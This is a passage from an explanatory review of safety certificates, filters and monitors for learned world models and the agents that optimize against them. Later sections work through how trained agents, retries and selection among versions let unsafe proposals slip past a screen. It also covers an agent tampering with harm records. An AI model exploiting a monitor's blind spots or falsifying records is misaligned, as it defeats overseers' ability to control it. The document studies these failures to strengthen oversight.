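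Yu and colleagues tested the method on a cart with a pole, a quadrotor and two navigation tasks, with five training runs for each. It had fewer total violations during training than any of the seven methods they compared it with, and almost none by the end. When they removed the shield, the trained policy still broke the constraints at times. They explain that λ has an upper limit, so an action with Z barely above zero receives only a small penalty. If the limit were 10, an action with Z = 0.01 would receive a penalty of only 0.1, and a slightly larger reward would outweigh it. The shield prevents this by blocking the action however large the reward is.

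These results are encouraging, but they concern violations in a system that keeps learning. They don't show how often the certificate rated a dangerous action as safe, or whether such mistakes would have become more common if the models and certificate had stopped improving.

### Staying where the model is certain

The second design is Dyna-SAuR, introduced in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026). In each round, it trains an ensemble of seven models on all the data so far, trains a filter inside the ensemble, and then trains a task policy with the filter switched on. The task policy's steps in the real environment become new data for the next round.

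Like UNISafe, the method counts leaving the "sufficiently certain set" as a failure. A step belongs to this set if the uncertainty caused by lack of data is below a limit. A second limit applies to the sum of this uncertainty over a rollout, because small errors can accumulate. Reaching the second limit ends the rollout without penalizing the filter.

The filter earns 1 for every step that is both safe and certain, and −100 for a step that isn't. Its expected discounted total, Q, gives a certificate of an unusual kind, which is a lower limit on the expected time to failure. With the discount factor γ = 0.99, that limit is

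log((1 − 0.01Q)/2) / log 0.99

For Q = 50, the expected time is at least log 0.25 / log 0.99, or about 138 steps. This bound applies to the model, and only if Q is exact. In practice, a neural network estimates Q.

The filter divides the possible actions in two and allows only one side, rather than approving or rejecting single actions. In the cart-pole task, the action is a force between −1 and 1. If the filter allows only forces of at least 0.5 and the task policy outputs −0.2, the cart receives 0.5. The policy loses 0.7 points of reward, the distance between the force it output and the force applied.

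The penalty trains the task policy to propose actions that the filter accepts, whether or not they are safe. During each round, the model and the filter stay frozen while the policy takes 40,000 real steps and many more imagined ones. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of whether a policy learns to propose unsafe actions that its filter accepts.

Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure in each of ten training runs on a cart-pole task, where the cart had to move quickly to a goal near the end of its track without dropping the pole or leaving the track. On this task and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of the three methods compared with it. One of those methods, which has no safety mechanism, earned higher returns on both tasks.

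The failure counts leave out the initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 initial steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Each round also trains the policy only briefly, and the next starts with a new policy, an updated model and a new filter. A policy that trained against one filter for 100 times as long might find mistakes that these policies didn't.

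Eisele and colleagues also checked whether the model was accurate inside the certain set, which a certificate of this kind requires. They took the first five models from one cart-pole training run and compared their predictions with the simulator on a grid of states, with 32 actions in each. Every tested step inside the certain set had an error below 0.01, and the region where the model was accurate was much larger than the set. This comes much closer to limiting the error in every state than a low average error would. But the check covered only two slices of the four-dimensional state space, one with the pole upright and still and one with the cart at rest in the middle of the track. Neither slice includes states where the cart moves fast with the pole tilted, which the policy has to pass through to reach the goal.

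## Can observations during deployment repair a certificate?

Eisele and colleagues could check their models against the ground truth because a simulator provided it. A deployed robot can make a narrower check at every step by comparing the observation its world model predicted with the one its cameras record. Several recent filters use the difference to become more cautious while the robot is running.

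### A threshold that follows the errors

Mootz and colleagues apply conformal calibration to danger scores, but it can also set a threshold for prediction errors. Suppose a developer has recorded 99 errors in a gripper's predicted position, evenly spread from 0.1 to 9.9 millimetres. If a new error is exchangeable with these, it has a 20% chance of exceeding the 80th smallest, which is 8 millimetres. If the table becomes slippery and the errors grow, that probability no longer holds.

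Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the threshold after every step. Call an error above the threshold a miss, let α be the target rate of misses, and let αₜ be the rate that the method uses to set its threshold at step t. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which raises the threshold, and each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01. In the run below, every error after the table becomes slippery is 8.95 millimetres. For simplicity, the method keeps using the original 99 errors.

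| Step | αₜ | Threshold (mm) | Miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 8.0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.16 | 8.4 | yes |
| 3 | 0.12 | 8.8 | yes |
| 4 | 0.08 | 9.2 | no |
| 5 | 0.09 | 9.1 | no |
| 6 | 0.10 | 9.0 | no |
| 7 | 0.11 | 8.9 | yes |
| 8 | 0.07 | 9.3 | no |

From step 8 on, the method misses on one step in every five, which matches the 20% target. If the errors had jumped to 30 millimetres, larger than any on record, it would have missed five times in a row. αₜ would then have reached 0, making the threshold infinite.

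When αₜ falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite and a miss is impossible, so αₜ never falls far below 0. For a similar reason, it never rises far above 1. Its decreases after misses and increases after hits must therefore nearly cancel over a long run. Gibbs and Candès prove that over T steps the share of misses differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + η)/(ηT). With the numbers above, this bound is 17/T, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000.

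This bound holds for any sequence of errors, including one produced by a policy trained to cause them. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the whole data stream. Setting the threshold to infinity on four steps out of five and to zero on the fifth would also satisfy the bound, even though this uses no information about the errors.

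### Comparing a critic with itself

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the rule to a filter like LatentSafe and calls the result ACoFi. The filter's critic, a network Q(z, a), estimates the safety value of taking action a in latent state z. One step later, the encoder turns the next observation into z′, and ACoFi puts V(z′) and the margin ℓ(z) into LatentSafe's Bellman equation to compute R, the value the estimate should have had. The error score is Q − R if the critic overestimated safety and 0 otherwise. The adaptive rule turns past scores into an extra margin that an action's safety value must clear before the filter allows the action.

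V comes from the same critic, so R can contain the critic's error. In the candy example, the critic has learned the false escape of lowering the arm, so it gives tipping a value of 0.5 instead of −0.85. For a jerk from upright, Q = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, 0.5} = 0.55. When the bag tips, the critic gives that state a value of 0.5, so R is also 0.55 and the score is 0. The arm then lowers the bag, with Q = 0.5, and the candy spills. The score rises to 1.35 only after the spill, when R = 0.05 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.85.

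ACoFi's own tests can't reveal this problem, because they count a state as unsafe when the critic's learned safety value is too low, and the filter relies on the same critic. In a simulated driving task with obstacles, the car spent 140 of 1,000 steps in unsafe states with a fixed threshold and 20 with ACoFi at its strictest setting. It reached an average of 1.2 goals per run with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi, compared with 5.9 without a filter. The guarantee also covers only learned values. In the long run, the learned value of the next state is no lower than the filter's calculated bound on at least a 1 − α share of the steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and say that it doesn't certify the fallback policy.

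### Comparing the prediction with the observation

Cao and Bansal's filter in *When World Models Lie* measures the world model's error more directly, as the distance after each step between the latent the model predicted and the latent the encoder infers from the new observation. The adaptive rule converts these distances into a radius. The filter then draws a ball of that radius around the model's next prediction, searches it by gradient descent for the latent with the lowest safety value, and compares that value with its threshold.

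Cao and Bansal cap the ball's radius because a very large ball would include latents that correspond to no possible scene. For a simulated arm, they computed the 90th percentile of the errors in each of 100 held-out recordings, then set the cap near the 95th percentile of those 100 values. The radius starts at the cap in each run and shrinks if the predictions are good.

Suppose the model predicts an upright bag, with a value of 1, and the ball is wide enough to include the latent for a tipping bag. With correct safety values, the lowest value in the ball is −0.85 and the filter intervenes. If V has learned the false escape, the lowest value is 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.3, so the filter doesn't intervene. The search allows for an error in the predicted state, but it uses safety values calculated with the same faulty model. The comparison with reality isn't fully independent of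 the model either, because the encoder receives the predicted latent along with the new image.

### Slippery ground, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car. They trained the world model on 1,500 drives, then added a zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi all let the car hit an obstacle. UNISafe treats states with high ensemble disagreement as failures, but its networks had all been trained on drives at normal speed. Its disagreement score was not noticeably different inside the zone and stayed below the threshold until the collision. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone because the critic's safety estimate was rising. The gap between predicted and observed latents rose sharply, and the new filter steered the car away in time. This example shows only one drive,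 so it doesn't provide a failure rate.

In a larger simulated test, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the model's natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as its competitors. When the researchers changed the model's time step or delayed its observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar, repeatedly returned control to the fallback policy, and stalled. The new filter had the most successes and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. It also left more runs unfinished than before, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

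The hardware test used a robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs. Under familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed recordings. When the arm jerked the tomato out, LatentSafe and ACoFi rescued few, while UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. When observations were ten steps (about two thirds of a second) old, the new filter made twice as many rescues as the next best, a difference of at most ten runs because there were 20 failed recordings per condition.

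The recordings didn't react to the filter, as in UNISafe's Jenga test, and the arm's task policy in simulation had learned by imitation. Nobody has yet trained a policy with this filter switched on. Such a policy might find a weakness that fixed thresholds don't have. If it moves predictably for a while, the recorded errors become small and the ball shrinks, leaving little margin when the filter checks the next sudden movement. The jerked tomato is some evidence against this worry, but the jerk was a preset disturbance, not one that a policy had learned to time.

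### What the guarantee bounds

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the observed latent falls outside the ball. With the settings of the tomato experiment, the probability is at least 75% that this happens in no more than a fraction 0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T of the run's T steps. The 0.2 is the adaptive rule's target, and the 0.25 allows for errors larger than the cap. In a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, the limit is 56% of the steps.

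Stricter settings would lower this number, but it still wouldn't be a failure rate, because a few steps determine whether the vase falls and the theorem allows the misses to occur on exactly those steps. A latent inside the ball doesn't prove safety either, since V may be wrong there and gradient descent may not find V's lowest value.

The part of the theorem about the cap also requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration recordings. The filter can break this assumption when it intervenes as intended, because the fallback policy then pulls the arm back from the vase, and the calibration recordings may contain no such movements. In that case, the cap may be too small for the errors these movements produce.

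Another limit is that an observed error can prevent the next mistake but comes too late if the first one is irreversible. The car skidded for several steps before it reached the obstacle, so the first large errors served as a warning. The mistaken model of the candy bag, however, correctly predicts that a jerk will tip the bag, so the prediction error on that step is zero. The first error appears when the arm lowers the bag and the candy falls out.

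### When the margin changes the behaviour

A filter's interventions can make a safe system unsafe, as well as making a calibration inaccurate. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct a system that is always safe without a conformal safety margin but not always safe with one. Its single state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model predicts that an input u raises x at the rate u, but the input actually lowers x at the rate (1 + x)u.

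The original controller always applies u = −0.3, so x rises in the real system and every run is safe. The developer measures the model's largest error in each of these runs and takes the 90th percentile, 1.34, as the margin. A barrier filter with this margin requires the model's predicted rate of increase in x to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x, so it replaces −0.3 with an input of 0.84 or more. This pushes the real x down, and every run becomes unsafe within two seconds. The model's error exceeds 1.34 in all of these runs, although the calibration was correct for the original controller's runs.

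A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but the circularity is general. The margin determines the controller, which determines where the system goes and therefore how large the errors are. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the circle by changing the margin in small steps. In each round, they run the current controller, compute the conformal threshold q from its errors, and choose a new margin r′ that satisfies

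r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

where r is the old margin and κ limits how much the errors can grow when the margin changes. If r = 1, q = 0.7 and κ = 0.3, the new margin is 0.77 instead of 0.7. The extra 0.07 pays for the change in behaviour.

With a valid barrier function, the next controller is then safe with the chosen probability, even though nobody has run it yet. Few results in this field cover a controller before its first run. The difficulty is κ, which depends on how sharply the true system can respond to a small change in state or input. The developer must know or estimate this sensitivity, as with Wabersich and colleagues' error set. The resulting limit grows exponentially with the length of the run.

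They tested the method in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, using 200 new calibration runs in each of 20 rounds and aiming to keep model error within the margin in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once held in 66.8% of runs, one recalibrated every round without the extra term held in 87.2%, and one recalibrated with the term held in 99.8%. No run hit an obstacle under any of the three margins. Whether a claim about model error is true does not determine whether the system behaves safely.

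The number of real-system runs required rises quickly for stricter certificates. For a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the inequality in their proof requires about 15,000 runs per round. A tighter calculation, which uses the largest error in the sample as the threshold, requires 299.

Other people can also react to the robot's caution. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not cross in front of a fast one. Its planner uses the same kind of correction and has to start from a distance already known to be safe. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly until the behaviour stops changing. This is sure to work only if each change in the safety distance causes a smaller change in the next one.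 The process settles if adding 10 centimetres leads to adding another 5 and then 2.5, but it may never settle if the next increases are 12 and then 14. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the sensitivity correction to groups of robots.

### Calibrating how far to optimize

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address a policy chosen by optimization. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is already acceptable, and an optimized policy π that nobody has tested. Their method mixes the two by limiting how much more often the new policy may take an action than the old one did. The probability of each action becomes proportional to

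min{ π(a), β π₀(a) }

Suppose the safe policy jerks the bag 1% of the time and lifts it slowly otherwise, the optimized policy jerks it half the time, and only jerks spill candy. With β = 2, the jerk gets a weight of 0.02 and the slow lift 0.5, so the mixed policy jerks the bag in 0.02/0.52 = 3.8% of cases. With β = 3, it jerks the bag in 5.7% of cases. If every jerk causes a spill and the developer accepts a 5% risk, the largest acceptable β is about 2.6.

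In practice, the developer has to estimate these risks from the safe policy's recorded outcomes, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. Estimating the risk of many mixtures and picking the one with the largest β whose estimated risk is within the limit would bring back the optimizer's curse, because selection favours estimates that are too low. Prinster and colleagues instead start with a small β, increase it step by step, and stop before the first value at which a cautious estimate exceeds the limit. They prove that the expected risk of the chosen policy is at most the limit plus a term for how much β would change if one recorded outcome were different.

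This proof uses no world model, so model error can't invalidate it. Optimization pressure on π can't either, because β restricts what π can do however it was trained. The method needs an existing safe policy, exact action probabilities for both policies, and situations that keep arising with the same frequency. The safe policy must also, at least occasionally, take every action the new one might take. The guarantee is an average over situations, so it can hold even if one rare situation is very dangerous. Calculating the exact weights takes too much computation, so the experiments use approximations.

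Those experiments concern medical answers, the selection of training data and synthetic sequence design, not robots. A robot's run consists of many actions, and small changes in their probabilities multiply, which is also why coverage ratios grow so quickly over long tasks. If a new policy makes each action in a run 5% more likely than the old one did, a run of 100 actions becomes about 130 times as likely. A limit on how much more likely a whole run can become would therefore keep the robot very close to its old behaviour.

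### Refitting the model

These methods all leave the world model unchanged. The alternative is to retrain it on what the current policy does, as WoVR did once and Ross and Bagnell recommend doing repeatedly. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this continuously on a real robot arm. While the arm practises, a video model trains on its latest attempts and generates variations with slightly altered movements. The policy then trains on both the real and the generated attempts.

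The model predicted held-out video poorly when it was trained only on human demonstrations. Refitting it with the robot's own attempts added to the data improved the standard measure of image error by 19.4 decibels, which corresponds to cutting squared pixel error by a factor of almost 90. Xue and colleagues attribute this improvement to the variety of the attempts, which include failures and recoveries that demonstrations leave out.

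Across five tasks, the average success rate was 82%, compared with 56% for a method that practised only in reality, and training took 23,000 steps instead of 56,000. The researchers limited the generated data while the policy was still uncertain. Without that limit, success on a task where the arm inserts a block into a hole fell from 95% to 61%, slightly below the 63% for practice without any generated data.

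The model improves because the robot makes mistakes in reality. On the insertion task, a person had to correct the arm during 24% of its practice. On the hardest task, moving a ring from one peg to another, the final policy still failed in 58% of trials. A dropped ring does little harm, but the developer can collect training recordings of a failure that injures someone only from accidents or from staged scenes with props.

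Xue and colleagues don't compute a safety certificate, and refitting the model wouldn't preserve one, because the old safety values describe the old model. The developer has to compute them again. The policy then trains in the new model and may reach states that appear in neither the refitting data nor the old calibration runs. The developer therefore needs new calibration runs after each round. These have to be separate from the runs used for refitting, because a model's errors are usually smaller on its training data than on new data.

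Repeating the process also raises the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. If each of 20 rounds issues a certificate that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, that chance is 64%. Keeping it to 5% would require a confidence of about 99.75% in each round. This takes more real runs, all of them with a policy whose certificate is still incomplete.

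## What can an overseer conclude from a certificate for an agent that optimizes?

A developer who refits a world model and repeats the calibration knows how the policy changed in between, but an overseer (whoever decides whether an agent may act) may see only the final certificate. To judge how far to trust it, the overseer needs to know what has optimized against the world model used to compute it.

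### Three arrangements

An overseer can read the predictions of the agent's own world model, but the agent's search has already optimized against that model, even if nobody trained the agent to look safe. When the planner from the earlier example proposes the best-looking of a hundred ways to carry the candy, all with a true margin of 0, the estimate that the overseer reads for that plan averages 2.5. The model's unfavorable predictions are more credible than its favorable ones. If it predicts a spill even for the top-ranked plan, the overseer should take that seriously, because the search selected against predicted spills. The problem gets worse if the overseer's objections are used to train the world model, because training can then reduce objections by changing the predictions instead of the plans.

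An overseer can also screen each proposed action with a separate world model. If the two models' errors are independent, the planner's search does not favor plans that the second model overestimates. The second model's estimate for the chosen plan then averages 0 and exceeds a threshold of 2 only 2% of the time. But two models trained on the same recordings tend to share errors, as the members of an ensemble do. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second model's estimate averages 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, and the plan passes about half the time. The screen also comes under direct optimization pressure if its results influence what the agent proposes next, through training, retries or the developer's choice among trained versions.

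In the third arrangement, a developer certifies a policy in simulation before release and the overseer receives the result. If the policy was trained elsewhere and the developer runs the certification once, nothing has optimized against the simulator. If the policy was trained in that simulator, training has already searched the simulator for errors to exploit. A developer who adjusts and resubmits each rejected policy also searches for them, but more slowly. If the procedure wrongly passes an unfit policy 5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unfit versions passes is about 40%.

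According to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, the value of such an evaluation depends on whether the evaluating model is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates and whether its simulated conditions cover those in which the system will operate.

### From a 2% miss rate to 60%

Suppose that 10% of an agent's proposals are unsafe, and that a screen approves every safe proposal and 2% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it approves 900 safe actions and 2 unsafe ones, so about 0.2% of approved actions are unsafe. The developer then trains the agent to complete tasks, and an action can complete a task only if the screen approves it. Unsafe shortcuts are quicker, so training makes half of the proposals unsafe and shifts the unsafe ones to situations where the screen approves 60% of them. Out of 1,000 proposals,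 the screen now approves 500 safe actions and 300 unsafe ones.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Unsafe proposals | Missed by the screen | All proposals rejected | Unsafe share of approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| After training | 50% | 60% | 20% | 37.5% |
| After more training | 50% | 90% | 5% | 47% |

The screen is the same in all three rows, and it would still miss only 2% of the original agent's unsafe proposals. That figure depends on the original agent as well as the screen, so it doesn't measure how often the screen misses the trained agent's unsafe proposals. Most of the increase in the unsafe share of approved actions comes from the combination of a larger share of unsafe proposals and a higher miss rate. If only the share of unsafe proposals had risen, 2% of approved actions would be unsafe, and if only the miss rate had risen, 6%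 would be.

The rejection rate is a poor warning sign. It doubles at first but falls to half its original level by the last row, so an overseer might conclude that the agent has learned to behave safely.

Retries can cause a milder version of the problem without any training. Suppose the agent tries an unsafe shortcut on one task in ten, and after each rejection submits a slightly different version, up to 50 times. If the screen has an independent 2% chance of missing each version, the shortcut gets through on 64% of those tasks, and 6.6% of all approved actions are unsafe. A limit of three attempts would keep that share at about 0.6%.

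A developer who chooses among trained versions can favor one whose unsafe actions get past the screen, even if the agent never reacts to the screen. Suppose 5% of version A's proposals are unsafe, and the screen catches 98% of those. Version B makes unsafe proposals 10% of the time, in a form that the screen catches only 30% of the time. The screen rejects 4.9% of A's proposals and 3% of B's, so a developer who prefers fewer rejections releases B. About 7% of B's approved actions are unsafe, compared with 0.1% of A's.

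An overseer can detect the larger failures by checking a small random sample of approved actions. After the training in the table's second row, a sample of 20 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one unsafe action, compared with 4% before training. This works only if the people checking can recognise an unsafe action, preferably before the agent carries it out.

### Guaranteed safe AI

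*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the most ambitious case for model-based certificates. Under its definition, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the model. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of caution.

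They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a deeper theory of engineering brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

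The proposal also doesn't depend on how the AI was trained, which in principle makes it robust to optimization in the same way as Wabersich and colleagues' filter. But the strength of the guarantee depends on the kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank these from Level 0, no model, to Level 5, a specification that holds in all possible worlds. Trained black-box simulators, including the video and latent models used for robots, are Level 1. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at Level 4, it is a formally verified abstraction of the laws of physics.

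A footnote gives the transfer bound in the form (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the largest chance of a model error on any one of n steps. As before, ε has to bound the chance of error on the steps the optimized policy takes.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may stop tracking harm once an AI optimizes for it, so a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI plans well. The same reasoning applies to the world model. They also require a specification that the AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing afterwards. The candy planner would then stop at the first plan with an apparent margin of 2 instead of searching a million plans for the highest apparent margin. This helps if good plans are common, but if every plan has a true margin of 0, the planner keeps searching until an error makes one appear to have a margin of 2.

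### Critics and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) expects formal verification to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour over short periods. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults. This gave no guarantee about the landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

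Dickson also says the proposal's supporters hope for a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal doesn't depend on this, because the specification may allow a stated probability of harm. That answers the objection to absolute proofs, but proving even a 1% limit requires a known bound on the model's errors.

Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a proof relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

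Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies to these critics that a model can be sound without being exact (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it can be right without predicting the exact temperature, and a proof based on that bound is valid.

The two sides disagree most clearly about viruses. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of the human body over years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that a guarantee against infection would only require checking whether any viral protein can get the virus into a human cell, though this would also reject some useful gene therapies. But Dickson mentions that someone could also cause harm by inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing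 tools. A model that soundly covers one route to harm doesn't protect against an agent that finds another by optimizing.

Ammann also suggests verifying only short periods. An advanced controller may act as long as the model shows that a simpler backup controller could still recover over the next two steps. LatentSafe's filter has a similar structure and is also vulnerable to false escapes. To handle remaining errors, Ammann proposes a run-time monitor that switches to the backup when observations contradict the model. A critic in the comments objects that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That seems too strong, because the guarantee is conditional on the model and a monitor can test that condition. However, the monitor may switch too late, because the first observation that contradicts the model may be the spill itself.

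One of Ammann's ideas limits optimization more directly. If a verifier accepts an answer only when it is provably the unique correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline. Where uniqueness is too strict, the overseer could limit how many accepted answers the AI can choose from. Suppose one in a thousand answers that the verifier accepts is harmful, and the AI can tell which ones are. The chance that at least one is harmful is 0.8% if the AI has 8 accepted answers to choose from and 64% if it has 1,024, even though the verifier's error rate is the same.

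Even defenders of the approach don't propose it for certifying every kind of agent. Ammann recommends it for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but considers it unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests of an AI are spot checks. An alternative is to estimate the risk of each action as it comes up. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive bounds on this risk in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their guardrail weights many possible theories of the world by how well each explains the data and how plausible it was beforehand. It then takes the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still credible.

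The guardrail ranks theories by weight and counts a theory as credible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and give probabilities of 1%, 5% and 90% that jerking the candy bag causes a spill. Their fractions are 1, 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 and 0.1. With α = 0.2, the guardrail drops the third theory and estimates the risk at 5%, the highest probability among the other two. With α = 0.05, it keeps all three and estimates 90%. A weighted average of all three would give 11%.

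Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm for any action at any time. The bound therefore still covers the action an agent picks after searching through a million for one with a low estimate. The theorem requires the true theory to be among those considered and the guardrail to compute the weights exactly, but the data need not be independent samples.

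The condition on α can be strict. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00000005, so the guardrail has to account for some very unlikely theories. Another of their results, for independent data, does not require choosing α. It guarantees that a cautious theory will eventually give a valid bound, but does not specify how much data this takes.

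One test of the guardrail used a game with ten levers that "explodes" if a pull yields too much reward, so reward conflicts with safety. The true theory was one of 1,024 that started with equal weight, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, and few when α was close to 1, where explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average.

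Another test measured how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem requires. But for actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, the estimate was usually too low. The overall rate was high because of less dangerous actions. An agent that seeks high rewards would encounter the dangerous actions more often, so an overseer needs to know the error rate for those actions.

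The guardrail also has to learn what counts as harm, and records of harm can be wrong. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well, however much data there is. If an agent tampers with the records, the second theory fits the new data better, even though it is wrong. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories until the first tampering attempt. If tampering is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can then try to block that attempt.

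*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* critiques this bound and asks whether anyone can enforce its assumptions without presupposing the safety they are meant to establish. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the weights and find the cautious theory. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in this estimator. The theorem's guarantee holds under optimization over actions when the estimate is exact. When the estimate is approximate, the problem in the screening example returns, because training can move the agent towards actions whose risk the network underestimates.

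*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the different danger that the predictor behind the guardrail develops aims of its own. It bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose guarded use raises the odds of a harmful event by more than a set amount. LawZero, the organization Bengio founded to develop such predictors, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says that it doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. A world model that wrongly predicts an upright candy bag makes that kind of mistake, and an agent can exploit it even if the predictor has no aims.

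### How far the evidence reaches

Wang and colleagues grade evidence separately by how directly it concerns a learned world model and by what the study measured. The most direct evidence (E1) tests such a model or its contribution to a decision. E2 tests a neighbouring component, E3 tests a whole system without isolating the model's part, and E4 supplies only background. The study may have measured predictions, the choice of plans, executed behaviour, or sustained operation with monitoring and updates. Even an E1 study can measure only predictions.

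By these criteria, UNISafe's Jenga test is direct evidence about behaviour, but it used replayed actions. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction for attacks, arguing that a test with fixed disturbances can't support a claim of robustness against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. They also point out that a model that is well calibrated on average may be poorly calibrated on the plans a planner selects. An overseer needs measurements of both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans chosen from its predictions, but few experiments in the works Wang and colleagues cite provide both.

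Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that better prediction alone won't close this gap. Safety assurance aims for justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended setting, but world models usually leave out operating limits, assumptions and safety constraints. A car validated in clear weather may predict traffic well, but someone still has to specify how much fog invalidates the certificate.

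The experimental evidence comes from robots, games and simulated control tasks. Applying it to a language-model agent that writes software or sends emails is an argument by analogy. Wang and colleagues treat a study of language agents as background unless it tests a specific dependence on a learned world model. The arithmetic of selection still applies to language agents, because it doesn't depend on whether the unsafe proposal is a steering command or a line of code, but the measured error rates don't transfer. Language agents may also be harder to screen, because the overseer has no physical margin to measure and the agent can phrase the same action in many ways.

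### What a certificate should state

These results suggest that any certificate an overseer is meant to rely on should include four entries. The right-hand column gives an example of each for the robot arm with the candy, using invented numbers.

| Entry | Too little | Enough to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Error assumption | "The model is 99.9% accurate." | Total variation error averages at most 0.001 per step on data from policy version 7; no limit is known for single states. |
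| Policies covered | "The arm is safe." | Version 7 only, with the listed bags and tables. |
| Optimization since | No entry | No training after certification; 12 versions compared; at most 3 retries per task. |
| Real failures | "No failures in 10,000 simulated runs." | No spills in 300 real runs of version 7, chosen before the runs began. |

How much each entry matters depends on the others. The record of optimization hardly matters if the error limit holds in every state and the overseer has good reason to believe it. If the limit is only an average, any further training voids the certificate, and the real runs are the best evidence. If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the overseer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, whatever the model's errors are. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without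 a failure.

The record of optimization should include indirect selection, because a developer can truthfully report that nobody trained on the screen's verdicts even if it chose the release from 50 versions by their rejection rates. Wang and colleagues propose a similar rule for research claims. They mark a claim as incomplete unless it names its operating conditions, the model and deployment version, the measurement, the test data and the deepest consequence demonstrated.

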